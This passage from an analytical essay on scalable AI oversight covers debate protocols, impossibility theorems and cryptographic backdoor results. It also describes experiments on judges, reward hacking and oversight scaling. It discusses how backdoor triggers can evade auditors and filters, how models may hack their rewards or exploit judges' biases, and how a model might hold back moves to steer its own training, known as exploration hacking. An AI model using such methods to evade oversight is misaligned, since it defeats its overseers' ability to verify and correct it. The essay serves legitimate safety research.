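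Suppose instead that the argument has ten levels, and that each claim has three true subclaims and needs only a majority of them to hold. The argument then has 59,049 final claims, ρᵈ⁺¹ is about 86, and for ε = 1% the bound on Bob's size is about 10¹³ × *n*, ignoring the constant. Writing out the whole argument would take far less work. The protocol saves work only for much longer arguments, because each further level triples the number of final claims but multiplies 1/η² by only 2.25. If a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, ρ equals *q*, and the bound grows faster than the argument.

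Soundness does not require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument. But she may offer several pieces of evidence for each subclaim to make her argument stable. This is safe only if the evidence is independent, and the protocol does not check that it is. AISI warns that many pieces of evidence can look independent but come from the same source. Irving adds that the debaters must be similar models with access to the same heuristics. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may make arguments that he cannot defend against.

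The protocol does not solve the judge's original dilemma, because it rejects long, fragile arguments for true answers as well as false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle some questions even if both debaters know the answer, and leave open whether another protocol could work without requiring stability. They suggest that Alice might prove fragile mathematical claims in Lean and use the new debate for claims based on noisy evidence, but this would not help with a contract in which every clause matters.

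### The missing proof about the estimator

The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but developers would have to find him. The proof constructs him by repeated correction, starting with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If a simple test that uses Alice's program can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers by at least δ on average, the construction shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. After at most about 2 to the power *q* divided by δ² corrections, no such test remains, and Alice can no longer benefit from his errors.

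Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each correction requires the true answers, and the only known general way to get them takes exponential time. Developers would instead train Bob on many debates and hope that he becomes good enough.

AISI thinks the exponential-time algorithm is probably necessary and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks under what natural assumptions a polynomial-time algorithm would work, and whether (ε, ρ)-stability is the right definition. AISI posed these questions before the correction.

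If human judgment is not a black box, the negative half of the request is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns questions for which both yes and no answers have checkable proofs. If P = NP, an algorithm could find these proofs, and so the true answers to the subclaims, in polynomial time. Finding a test that exposes Bob's errors is also an NP problem, as long as the questions can be sampled efficiently. The algorithm could then make all the corrections in polynomial time, for fixed *q* and a δ that is not too small. A proof that Bob's construction needs exponential time would rule this out, and so prove P ≠ NP.

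With black-box judgments, counting queries might be enough for a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask for lower bounds on Bob's size in that setting, with ρ held constant. The bound of ρᵈ/3 queries in the previous section is a partial answer, but it covers only the work Bob does during a debate, not the work needed to find him. Even a complete answer would leave open whether some other protocol can work without such an estimator.

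### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used the new protocol to train three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The smallest model trained for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the prover and the estimator held three debates per question, and larger models judged the final claims by majority vote. After every round, the estimator learned to match its probabilities to these verdicts, and the prover learned from its rewards after every fifth round.

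Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover behaved almost the same as the original model. Larger models did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%.

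Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not due to the small scale. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment did not test the incentives, and they themselves list the small models and short debates among the likely causes. They also did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that this training setup did not work, but it provides little evidence about whether obfuscated arguments would defeat a setup that did.

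Other experiments with stronger models have been more encouraging, but they tested different things. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better once the judge was capable enough, for example with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debaters and Opus 4.5 as the judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing the best of ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40%, but sometimes also led models to exploit the judge's mistakes.

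Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training on mathematics problems with another AI as the judge. When a single model trained for the judge's approval, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. An easily persuaded judge can cause such a decline without obfuscated arguments, so the improvement is not evidence that debate can handle obfuscated arguments.

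Irving considers the experiments that followed the physics debates "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He hopes for more studies with human debaters and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. For example, suppose every argument from a dishonest model contained one false claim among 1,024, and each debate ended with a check of one random claim. The chance of finding a false claim in 300 debates would be about 25%, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,070 debates. A smaller study could easily find that every claim it checked was true, even though every argument contained a false one.

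## Negative theorems from information limits and from cryptographic assumptions

Several researchers have published theorems on the impossibility of containing, aligning or auditing certain AI systems, without having to resolve P versus NP. Some of these theorems need no unproved assumption, because they are about problems that no computer can solve or the number of bits that two parties must exchange. Others assume that some form of cryptography is secure. Their implications for scalable oversight depend on exactly what they rule out and whether they still hold when a prover helps the judge.

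### No program can recognise every harmful program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016; journal version 2021) assumes a best case in which people can write, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of rules for keeping a superintelligence from harming anyone. Applying the rules requires knowing in advance whether a program will cause harm. Let Harm(R, D) be a checker that returns yes if running the program R on the data D harms humans, and no otherwise. The proof that no such checker exists relies on Turing's theorem about the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program ever stops.

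Turing's proof uses diagonalization, like the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. If a program called Halts could solve the halting problem, we could write a program Q that takes the text of a program and uses Halts to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. Q then runs forever if the answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When Q is given its own text, the answer from Halts is therefore wrong, so Halts cannot exist.

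No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it causes harm, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first simulates T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly if T stops on I, so checking it for harm would settle whether T stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

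The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs, and *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that an algorithm can still solve the halting problem for some inputs. A developer can therefore choose to run only programs that a cautious checker has cleared, though the checker will also reject some harmless ones.

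With a time limit, the problem becomes decidable. The checker can find out whether a program causes harm within a million steps on a given input by simulating those steps. It can also find out whether the program causes harm on any *n*-bit input within *n*² steps by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. The claim that no such input exists is a coNP statement, like the rare property in the no-coincidence conjecture. A proof that the judge cannot check such statements in polynomial time would prove P ≠ NP, so the same barrier applies to the bounded task.

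If the judge has no time limit, a prover can show that a program causes harm by naming the step at which this happens, because the judge can run the program that far. But some harmless programs have no proof that they are harmless. If they all had one, the judge could search through all possible proofs while running the program and eventually learn whether it is harmful, which would solve the halting problem. In a debate, Bob can name the harmful step whenever Alice wrongly calls a program harmless, so two honest, all-knowing debaters would be enough for the judge to learn the answer. No AI could be such a debater, though, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

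### How many bits it takes to agree

Communication lower bounds apply even to agents with unlimited computing power, because no amount of thinking tells one agent what only another one knows. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, uses them to study alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. The setting has these parameters:

- N is the number of agents, some human and some AI, who all start with their own beliefs.
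- M is the number of objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1.
- D is the number of possible states.
- ε is how far apart the agents' estimates of an objective may be at the end.
- δ is the probability with which they may fail to come that close.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, every protocol has to exchange at least a constant times

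M N² log(1/ε)

bits. A simple case shows where the logarithm comes from. Alice knows a number *x* between 0 and 1, an AI called Rob knows another number *y*, and the objective is their average. Their estimates will usually differ by more than ε until each knows the other's number to within about ε. For ε = 1%, that takes about seven binary digits per number. The factor N² reflects the requirement that every pair of agents agree.

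For one person, one AI and one objective, the formula gives about 27 bits at ε = 1%, ignoring the constant. For 1,000 objectives, it gives about 27,000 bits, or a page or two of text. The bound becomes prohibitive only if M or N is enormous. For instance, M is 2¹⁰⁰ if a task has 2¹⁰⁰ states and each needs its own objective. If eight billion people have to agree on a single objective, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁰ bits. In the abstract of the later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi accordingly writes that the overhead is unavoidable "once either M or N is large enough".

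Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement, with a number of messages of the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

D can grow exponentially with the length of a task's description, so Nayebi considers this impractical. But it isn't an impossibility theorem, because the lower bound above does not depend on D and a much faster protocol might exist. Nayebi also cites an earlier theorem by Aaronson, which shows that two agents who start from the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For ε = 1% and δ = 10%, that is about 100,000 messages, again ignoring the constant.

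A prover's help cannot reduce the number of bits needed for agreement. But a judge who supervises an AI needs a correct verdict, which does not require the parties to agree. Nayebi treats debate as a special case in which the two provers must agree exactly. That does not describe the scheme Irving and colleagues proposed well, since in their scheme Alice can keep insisting that 9 is prime after the judge has found that it is 3 times 3. The judge also does not have to learn everything the debaters know, which is why debate can save so much of the judge's time.

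### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that machine learning cannot produce safe AI at all. It begins with a paradox: developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of safe behaviour, but they would need a complete list to produce the examples that teach those rules. This is not convincing, because a lawyer can say which clauses in a contract are acceptable without being able to list every rule behind those judgments. The paper then adds five mathematical arguments.

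The computational result bears most directly on oversight. Yao argues that verifying the safety of a policy, meaning a rule that maps an AI's inputs to its outputs, is coNP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in coNP. Yao's summary adds that the check could take longer than the age of the universe and that the difficulty is not a matter of finding a clever shortcut. But whether a shortcut exists is the question of whether P = NP, which the paper does not settle. Even if P ≠ NP, the result implies only that some policies are hard to verify, and a developer may be able to train one that comes with a proof of safety.

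The result also changes when the judge has help. A single harmful input proves that a policy is unsafe, so a debate can decide whether the policy is safe with one move by Bob. Bob may be unable to find such an input, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments, but coNP-completeness does not imply that he must fail.

Yao says that verification stays hard even if some error is tolerable, but the paper's definition of ε-robust safety tolerates none. It requires that for every input, no input within a distance ε leads to a catastrophe, which is the same as requiring that no input at all does. The paper also defines an alignment error, which can be the fraction of inputs on which the policy is unsafe. Tolerating some error of this kind makes the judge's work much easier. Suppose the judge tries three million random inputs and accepts the policy if none of them leads to harm. The judge then accepts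 every perfectly safe policy, and has a 95% chance of rejecting one that is unsafe on one input in a million. For the same chance of rejecting a policy that is unsafe on one input in a billion, the standard Yao derives for highly capable systems, the judge needs three billion inputs. The real difficulties are that the test inputs may not resemble those that occur in use, and that the judge may not recognise harm.

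The other four arguments are weaker:

- **Geometry.** Yao argues that safe policies have zero volume among all policies, so that finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But the diagonal of a square has zero area, and anyone can pick a point on it. A computer also stores each weight of a network with finitely many digits, so if any setting of the weights is safe, the safe settings are a positive fraction of the total.
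- **Statistics.** To observe 100 cases of a one-in-a-million disaster, one needs about 100 million observations. This assumes that an AI can learn about disasters only from real ones, and not from simulations or written descriptions.
- **Information.** Yao claims that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store. Elsewhere the paper calls safety "a highly compressible concept". In any case, an AI can look rules up or ask people, so it does not have to store them all.
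- **Training.** Yao claims that training for capability generally works against safety. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

### Backdoors and filters

Theorems that rely on cryptographic assumptions are more relevant to practice because they apply to models that someone could build. Most are about backdoored models, which behave normally except on secret trigger inputs that make them do what the attacker wants.

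In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems about auditing models. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient auditor who can only run the model will find an input on which it differs from the clean version. If a variant of a certain lattice problem is hard, then for one training method, even an auditor who sees all the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

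In 2024 Christiano and colleagues studied a defender who has to detect a randomly chosen trigger when someone uses it. They showed that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do this reliably for polynomial-size circuits in general. A 2025 theorem by Ball and colleagues assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of time to solve even with many computers. Under that assumption, there are language models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no external filter with much less computing time than the model can tell from harmless ones.

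In all these theorems, the auditor, defender or filter works alone, and help can change the result. A trigger is a short proof that a backdoor exists, so a debater who knows the trigger can win by showing it to the judge. An honest debater who doesn't know it has to search for it, and in the first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues no efficient search succeeds. In that case, the honest debater cannot refute the false claim "this model has no backdoor" by running the model, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

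The person who trained the model could also help by proving to the judge which data and random numbers went into the training. The theorems concern the inspection of a finished model, so they do not rule out such a proof. The theorem about filters also does not cover a filter that can consult an AI as powerful as the model, since that AI can read the prompt as the model does.

It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to models whose overall structure people understand. AISI suggests studying a small, known circuit that calls opaque components. Most encryption needs large circuits, so AISI asks whether the results about hidden backdoors would change in this setting.

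### Why these theorems assume at least P ≠ NP

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. One candidate is multiplying two large primes, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Secure digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do.

If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because we can work back from any output to an input one bit at a time. "Is there an input that gives this output and begins with 0?" is an NP question, and *n* such questions recover an *n*-bit input. An obfuscator could find the smallest circuit the same way. A time-lock puzzle can also be solved this way, since anyone can check a guessed solution by recreating the puzzle from it.

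The defender against random triggers would succeed as well:

1. The defender runs the model on many random inputs and records the outputs.
2. The defender then finds a circuit of the same size that gives all the recorded outputs, fixing its description one bit at a time as above.
3. If the description has a million bits, there are 2^(1,000,000) possible circuits. One that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs passes *k* random tests with probability below 0.99*ᵏ*. With about 69 million tests, it is very likely that no such circuit passes them all.
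4. The trigger is rare, so it almost certainly does not appear among the tests. The copy then depends only on the model's normal behaviour, and has at least a 99% chance of giving the normal answer on a random trigger.
5. When somebody uses the trigger, the model and the copy disagree, and the defender raises the alarm.

A proof of the 2024 theorem without assumptions would also prove P ≠ NP. This is the barrier described in the earlier sections, and the cryptographic theorems avoid it by assuming statements that nobody can currently prove.

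Even if someone proved P ≠ NP, the theorems about backdoors and filters would still depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. P ≠ NP means only that, for some NP problem, every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and these may be very rare. Cryptography needs a way to generate instances that are almost always hard to solve, together with their answers.

### What autumn 2026 did to the assumptions

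The AI-generated results of late 2026 affected the usual assumptions very differently:

| Assumption | Negative results that use it | Standing on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | many lower bounds on running time | false |
| Structured lattice problems are hard | none of those above | weakened for quantum computers |
| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | backdoors hidden from an auditor who sees the weights | intact |
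| One-way functions exist | backdoors hidden from an auditor who runs the model; random triggers | intact, though some candidates may have fallen |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | random triggers | not refuted, since a refutation would prove P ≠ NP |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | filters | uncertain for the best-known candidate |

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this task takes at least some number of steps" is still correct, but we can no longer conclude anything about the task from it. As Szeider points out, this applies to every lower bound that assumes ETH or its stronger form SETH, which concerns formulas with longer brackets. The theorems about backdoors and filters assume neither, and lower bounds that assume only P ≠ NP are also unaffected.

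Some of the results that assumed ETH can be proved from a weaker assumption. Suppose a proof translates a formula of L bits into an oversight question of N = 2^√L bits, so that L = (log N)². If satisfiability took about 2ᴸ steps, the question would take about N^(log N) steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which has not been refuted, still implies that no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2 to the power L^0.9 steps. That is N to the power (log N)^0.8, which also grows faster than every polynomial. A theorem that needs the full exponential bound cannot be proved this way.

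Lattice cryptography is based on problems such as learning with errors (LWE), where the task is to find secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secrets are 3 and 5, and we keep only remainders after division by 17. Then 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41 leaves a remainder of 7, but the published value might be 8. Two exact equations would usually reveal both secrets. With errors, combining equations makes the errors grow, and nobody knows a fast method when there are hundreds of secrets. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE derive many equations from a few, which saves space but gives the problem an algebraic structure that an attacker might exploit.

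In November 2026 Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured LWE, which needs larger keys. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the algorithm's running time as *n* to the power of a constant times log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed.

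Deployed systems are not in immediate danger. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the standard schemes use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and the algorithm has an advantage only for extremely large ones. For *n* = 256, *n*^(log *n*) is 2⁶⁴, but CIRG estimates that using the algorithm to break even the smallest versions of two current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The constants therefore account for nearly all of these operations, and further research may reduce them.

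Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and no faster attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems of either type. CIRG adds that some of the other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. This is good for cryptography but bad for auditors, because the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on an unstructured lattice problem. The refutation of ETH has also led to attacks by ordinary computers. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, and Guan and colleagues cite a subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, which underlies much of today's encryption.

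On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had also found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish the methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and urged everyone to move to those standards sooner. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older systems, such as those based on factoring or elliptic curves, though the companies did not confirm this in the announcement.

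One-way functions could still exist even if factoring turned out to be easy. Given two candidates, *f* and *g*, the function that takes inputs *x* and *y* and outputs both *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) is one-way if either candidate is, because anyone who can reverse it can reverse both. Refuting the assumption that one-way functions exist would require a way to reverse every function that is easy to compute, and nobody has announced one. The theorem about filters is more vulnerable to a fast factoring algorithm, because the best-known time-lock puzzle relies on factoring being hard.

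Some of the positive results depend on the same assumptions. In the cryptographic protocol of Chen and colleagues, the judge can trust the fingerprints only if nobody can find two lists with the same fingerprint. If an attack broke all one-way functions, the theorems about undetectable backdoors would no longer apply, and such fingerprints would also be broken. Guan and colleagues cite growing scrutiny of cryptographic assumptions as one reason to prefer their rewinding protocol, which uses no cryptography.

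## How much weight theoretical optimism and pessimism deserve

Researchers have proved many guarantees for scalable oversight and few failures. How reassuring this is depends partly on how likely anyone was to prove a failure, and partly on how well the guarantees describe the systems that developers train.

### What the missing failure proofs tell us

Suppose someone thinks that a scheme is as likely to fail as to work, and then learns that nobody has proved that it fails. Let *d* be the probability that researchers would have found a proof by now if the scheme does fail. They cannot prove a failure that is not real, so Bayes' rule gives

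P(fails, given no proof) = ½(1 − *d*) / (½(1 − *d*) + ½) = (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

| Chance *d* that a real failure would have a proof by now | Probability of failure, given no proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 48.7% |
| 60% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

These values of *d* are only illustrations, but 5% fits the past much better than 60%. A proof that oversight fails on a problem in NP or PSPACE usually has to separate two complexity classes. Until November 2026, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed, even proving that a debate judge must read six bits more than the minimum would have improved on the best known circuit lower bound. We would therefore almost certainly have seen no failure proofs, whether or not the schemes work.

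The barriers do not explain everything, however, because researchers can still assume that P ≠ NP, or that some form of cryptography is secure, and then prove that a scheme fails. They have done this for auditors of backdoored models, and they have proved failures without any such assumption where human judgment is a black box. A lack of similar theorems about debate is therefore somewhat better evidence in its favour. If *d* is 20% for theorems of this type, the probability of failure falls to 44.4%, which is still a small change. If a scheme fails because training never produces good debaters, a theorem about the scheme's rules could not reveal the failure, so *d* is zero.

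The lack of proofs that oversight schemes must fail will be stronger evidence if AI systems continue to prove lower bounds. Aaronson wondered in November whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come "tomorrow", "next week" or in a year. If AI could routinely prove such separations, and had searched hard for a failure of debate without finding one, 60% might be a reasonable value for *d*. But outsiders can use these unsuccessful searches as evidence only if the companies publish them.

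### What a theorem about optimal play leaves open

It is easier to judge how much a guarantee contributes when it is part of a complete argument that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketched such an argument, called a safety case, for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent spends about 12 hours in an offline data centre, does work that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data, so the developers train it through debate and continue this training while they use it.

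The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers to only a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm at that error rate.

These claims rest on further premises, only some of which a proof can establish. In the table, the "full tree" means every possible argument and counterargument, with a human verdict at the end of every branch. Producing it would take far too much work, and debate is meant to reach the same answer by following one branch.

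| Claim | Premise | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters of realistic size can reach the equilibrium | a proof |
| 1 | Training can find them in reasonable time | results about a simpler kind of game |
| 1 | Training has settled down | rewards have stopped rising |
| 1 | The debaters are not holding back good moves | none yet |
| 2 | Debate gives almost the same answers as the full tree | a proof |
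| 2 | The full tree leads to true answers | theoretical arguments |
| 2 | Small errors do not change the tree's answer | none yet |
| 2 | People judge the final claims well | trial debates |
| 2 | The model that imitates these people is accurate | tests of its ability to deceive |
| 3 | Continued training corrects new errors | checks of the training set-up |
| 4 | A few bad actions cannot cause serious harm | analysis of possible attacks |

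Suppose, for illustration, that each of these 11 premises has an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is then 31%, or 39% if proofs make two of them certain. The agent might still be safe if a premise is false, but the safety case would no longer show that it is.

The two proofs also need to match what the safety case requires. Buhl and colleagues say the estimator, the debater who assigns probabilities, should need only a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. But in the corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate, the bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step.

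The biggest gap concerns exploration. A theorem about optimal play assumes that debaters use their best moves, but training can reinforce only moves that a debater tries. A model could avoid a strong objection to keep training from making such objections more common, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed test is to keep one debater, Alice, fixed and continue training her opponent, Bob, to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that Alice had not been holding back, though Bob might hold back during the test. Buhl and colleagues say they do not currently know how to get robust guarantees here.

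The full tree may also be wrong even if everyone plays well. Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. Rules for cross-examination can expose the trick, but prover-estimator debate does not include them. Some true answers may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a chain of arguments, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising.

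A low average error rate does not settle the fourth claim either. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. An average run has ten bad actions, and if errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million has 30 or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in two of every three runs and takes 30 bad actions in the third has the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent may use its errors as harmfully as possible, so they need a limit on bad actions that holds in every run.

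They themselves judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also applies only where a small number of errors is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection, that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a finished system. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The sketch includes continued training during use, but its list of harms would also need continuous attention.

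### Judges who make mistakes

The debate theorem assumes that the judge applies a known procedure without error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how debate affects people who start with mistaken beliefs. The experiments covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life. They included 507 people, chosen so that about half began with a false view of the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

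Debate raised people's share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Even with debate, people got about 42% of the questions wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

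More judges can turn a small advantage into a large one if their errors are independent. If each judge is right with probability 57.6%, a majority of 101 judges is right about 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues found some benefit from combining people's votes. When the votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But even when average accuracy is good, most people may be wrong on some questions. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right about a particular question, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. The theorem requires the judge to do better than chance on every question, and AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated.

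A dishonest debater could look for those biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about which suspect was guilty in a detective story. The researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or an early claim that frames everything after it. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). They worked for false accusations as well as true ones.

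This is good evidence that style affects judges, but it does not establish the title's claim that debate is compromised. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. They also kept only debates in which a trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. That probably makes the effect larger than it would be for an arbitrary trick, though a debater trained to win would also select effective tricks.

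### Debaters who are still learning

In training, debaters can learn to exploit the judge before they learn to expose lies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics problems so that the researchers could compare every verdict with the correct answer. A model trained for the approval of a weaker AI judge reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%. With a critic arguing against its solutions, it reached 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the two training methods.

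But the researchers first had to change the rules. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A word limit solved this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. Both debaters were the same model with the same knowledge, so equal debaters do not guarantee a fair game if the judge's bias favours one of the roles. The researchers think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

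Debaters also have to know something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles to compare a judge who hears only the AI that proposed an answer with one who also hears a critic. The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and made no measurable difference for the other two.

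In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could easily measure both conditions before relying on a debate.

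Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In theory, debate gets its reach into PSPACE from a large number of alternating moves, but an answer followed by a single objection corresponds to only the first few rows of the table of debates in the first section. The experiment is good evidence that criticism can help, but it hardly tests the mechanism behind the debate theorem.

Weak judges may do better when AIs collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus that the judge could check. For one pair of AIs, this method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. Two dishonest AIs could also agree on the same lie, a danger this comparison does not measure.

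### A growing gap in ability

All these experiments use particular models, but scalable oversight has to work as AI systems get further ahead of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of that gap. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight. The games were debate, Mafia (in which a group has to find the killer among its members), hiding faults in computer code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer.

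They measured skill with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player whose score in a game is *E* points lower than the opponent's wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*E*/400)).

A player's chance of winning is 50% when the Elo scores are equal and 9.1% at a 400-point disadvantage. Engels and colleagues estimated how each model's skill in the two roles depends on its general ability, which they measured with a separate Elo score based on people's preferences between chatbots.

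They then considered a chain of oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final AI is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and a point of general ability is worth one point in either role:

| Advantage of the overseer's role | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
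|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

A few small steps can be safer than one large one if the game favours the overseer, so a good protocol has to create that advantage. Without it, a chain of steps makes things worse, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates at a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for faults in code and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates fall further for larger gaps. The rate for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

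The trend in the debate game is more encouraging. Better judges won more often, while more capable debaters were not noticeably better at misleading them. If this continued, improving the judge would be worthwhile. But the result varied with the set of questions, and on one set neither role improved much. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to win, and the debates had only three rounds. The figures are a reason to doubt that short debates between models not trained to win can overcome a large capability gap between debater and judge, but they do not measure how often the protocols in the theorems fail.

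### Can pessimists rely on unproved conjectures?

A pessimist can reply that oversight may fail even if nobody can prove it, and that nearly all complexity theorists believe P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP. If these conjectures are true, there are problems a polynomial-time judge cannot solve alone, and some true statements have no short proof. But the conjectures do not imply that debate fails. An optimist needs them too, since debate gives the judge no additional power if P = PSPACE.

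The record of such beliefs in 2026 is mixed. AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and the common expectation that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. The two refuted beliefs were about exact rates of growth. P ≠ NP makes a much weaker claim, that no polynomial is enough, so the two refutations are only modest evidence against P ≠ NP. The five beliefs are also not a fair sample of everything theorists believe, because they are the ones AI happened to settle.

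After the refutation of ETH, Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, which took the odds from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, this implies that he considered the refutation about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, he raised the odds to 24 to 1.

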